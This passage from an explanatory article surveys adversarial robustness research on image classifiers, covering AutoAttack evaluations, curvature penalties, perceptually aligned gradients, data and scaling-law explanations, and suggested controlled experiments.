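A jagged surface can make a network look robust when the attack is just weak, so these results needed an independent test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, into AutoAttack. A network counts as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published networks, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One network's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

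The geometric penalties held up much better:

| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy as published | Under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |

CURE lost about as much as adversarial training did, and its WideResNet reached nearly nine tenths of the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network. A penalty on the shape of the error surface can therefore provide most of the benefit of adversarial training. It is still unclear how much of that benefit comes from lower curvature and how much from a gentler slope.

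### Gradients that people can read

The gradient of the error has one value for each pixel value, so it can be drawn as a picture. For an ordinary network, this picture looks like noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that in adversarially trained networks the gradient follows edges and other features that people use. When they attacked these networks with large changes to an image, the altered image often looked like a member of another class. For CIFAR-10, these changes had an ℓ2 length of up to 4.7, compared with 0.314 in training.

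Their explanation is that, for adversarial training, researchers choose perturbations that people should ignore. A network that learns to ignore them too has to rely on other features, which are more likely to be visible to people.

Suppose pixel i differs from the midpoint between two classes by μᵢ on average. In a linear classifier, a weight wᵢ on that pixel adds |wᵢ|μᵢ on average to the score for the right answer, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can subtract ε|wᵢ|. Under attack, the weight helps on average only if μᵢ is greater than ε, so training against the attack removes weight from faint differences and keeps it on strong ones, such as pen strokes. On handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier used even weakly predictive pixels, while one trained against attack gave no weight to pixels whose predictive strength fell below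 a threshold.

This effect does not require adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only a curvature penalty (CURE) on a network for house numbers, and found that its adversarial perturbations also resembled digits of the wrong class.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared input gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a natural image, using LPIPS to measure the similarity. As networks became more robust, their gradients moved closer to that direction, but the most robust ImageNet networks in the study became less accurate and less aligned. The best-aligned networks were accurate and relatively insensitive to changes off the data manifold. If a network hardly responds to such changes, its gradient has to lie mostly along the manifold, where a step turns one natural-looking image into another.

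Readable gradients therefore suggest that robust networks and people are sensitive to some of the same directions, probably because both learned from natural images. They do not show that the two share a whole geometry, since Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks still disagree with people more than people disagree with one another.

### Too few examples

A rival explanation is that networks learn the troublesome geometry when they have too little data. Schmidt and colleagues found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), which Tsipras and colleagues cite, that robust training may need more examples than ordinary training.

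One training example can be enough for accuracy but too few for robustness. For example, suppose each image has 3,072 values. In one class, each value has a mean of +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Every value has random noise with a standard deviation of 4.3. A linear classifier can reverse the signs of the training examples from the second class, then use the average of all the examples as its weights.

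| Training examples | Error on unaltered images | Error when an attacker can change each value by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 0.2% | about 57% |
| 5 | almost none | about 0.2% |
| 20 | almost none | almost none |

When a classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. The noise nearly cancels out on a new image, but an attacker can exploit every wrong weight at once. Training on more examples removes the noise and makes the classifier robust without changing the method.

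Extra data also helped real networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two methods with the highest CIFAR-10 scores, 59.5% and 56.0%, both used additional training data. But Stutz and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks remained vulnerable even with more data, no matter how well they generalised.

Tsipras and colleagues describe a task on which even unlimited data would not help. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others each agree with it only slightly. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes. They proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, while a classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. A shortage of data can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

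### How far more data and computing can go

Image generators can supply training pictures in almost any number. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They fitted the error under attack with a formula of the form

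A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and E remains. Both B and E also depended on how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones.

Guided by these fits, the team trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record, and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. A third used the same amount of training computation as an earlier record holder and beat it by about a point with less than a third of the parameters.

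The fits also predicted a ceiling near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect generated pictures. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ operations, which the researchers estimated as roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. These are long extrapolations from networks of one basic design, so a better design or training method could greatly change the amount of computing needed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough network capacity and data. The scaling results support the idea that more capacity and data help, but they suggest that relying on scale alone would take an extreme amount of computing.

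To find out what the ceiling meant, three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as when a horse now looked like something else. The rest of the 727 showed no clear object.

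Assuming people would have labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is weak evidence for the prediction because the study had only three human participants, all from the research team. The attack also targeted this particular network, and an attack on a better network would produce different images.

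Some attacks on the best networks alter the picture for people too, so they are not examples of a change that only a network registers. But in the check, 1,902 of the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong still fitted their labels. The network would have got about 632 test images wrong without any attack, so at least 1,270 failures, or 12.7% of the test set, were ordinary adversarial examples. Removing the images that no longer fitted their labels raises the network's score only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

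Progress on this benchmark seems to have been slow since then. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and the newest, including Bartoldson and colleagues' network, dated from 2024.

Small perturbations still affect models that describe pictures in words, too. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues asked three open models with 4 billion to 7 billion parameters to describe 100 ImageNet photographs. They tested limits on pixel changes from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 steps in an 8-bit file if values run from 0 to 1. The descriptions stayed similar in meaning at the lower end and were clearly worse at the upper end. Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions degraded most and Gemma 3's least. All three models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

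### Changing one quantity alone

A cleaner test of curvature would start with an ordinary network and record, for each image, the gap between the leading class scores and how steeply that gap changes. Further training would then use a penalty to lower the curvature of the scores while holding the gap, its steepness and the accuracy on unaltered images constant. If curvature matters by itself, accuracy under AutoAttack should rise as curvature falls. The penalty would have to act on the scores rather than the usual error, because Qin and colleagues' proof shows that curvature and slope are hard to separate in that error.

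The reverse experiment, training a network against attacks while keeping its curvature high, would be just as informative. If the network still became robust, low curvature would not be necessary for robustness.

Two experiments come closer to this standard. Melamed and colleagues started training from smaller weights, which moved the boundary away mainly in the unused directions. Stevinson and colleagues widened the bottleneck, which reduced the overlap between class directions but barely improved robust accuracy on photographs.

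The evidence on the size of class regions is further from a controlled test. Salvatore and colleagues varied dimension by itself only in their ellipsoid model, where a shorter distance follows from the mathematics. A direct test could train a real network with a penalty on the spread of the images it confidently assigns to each class, without showing it any attacked photographs.
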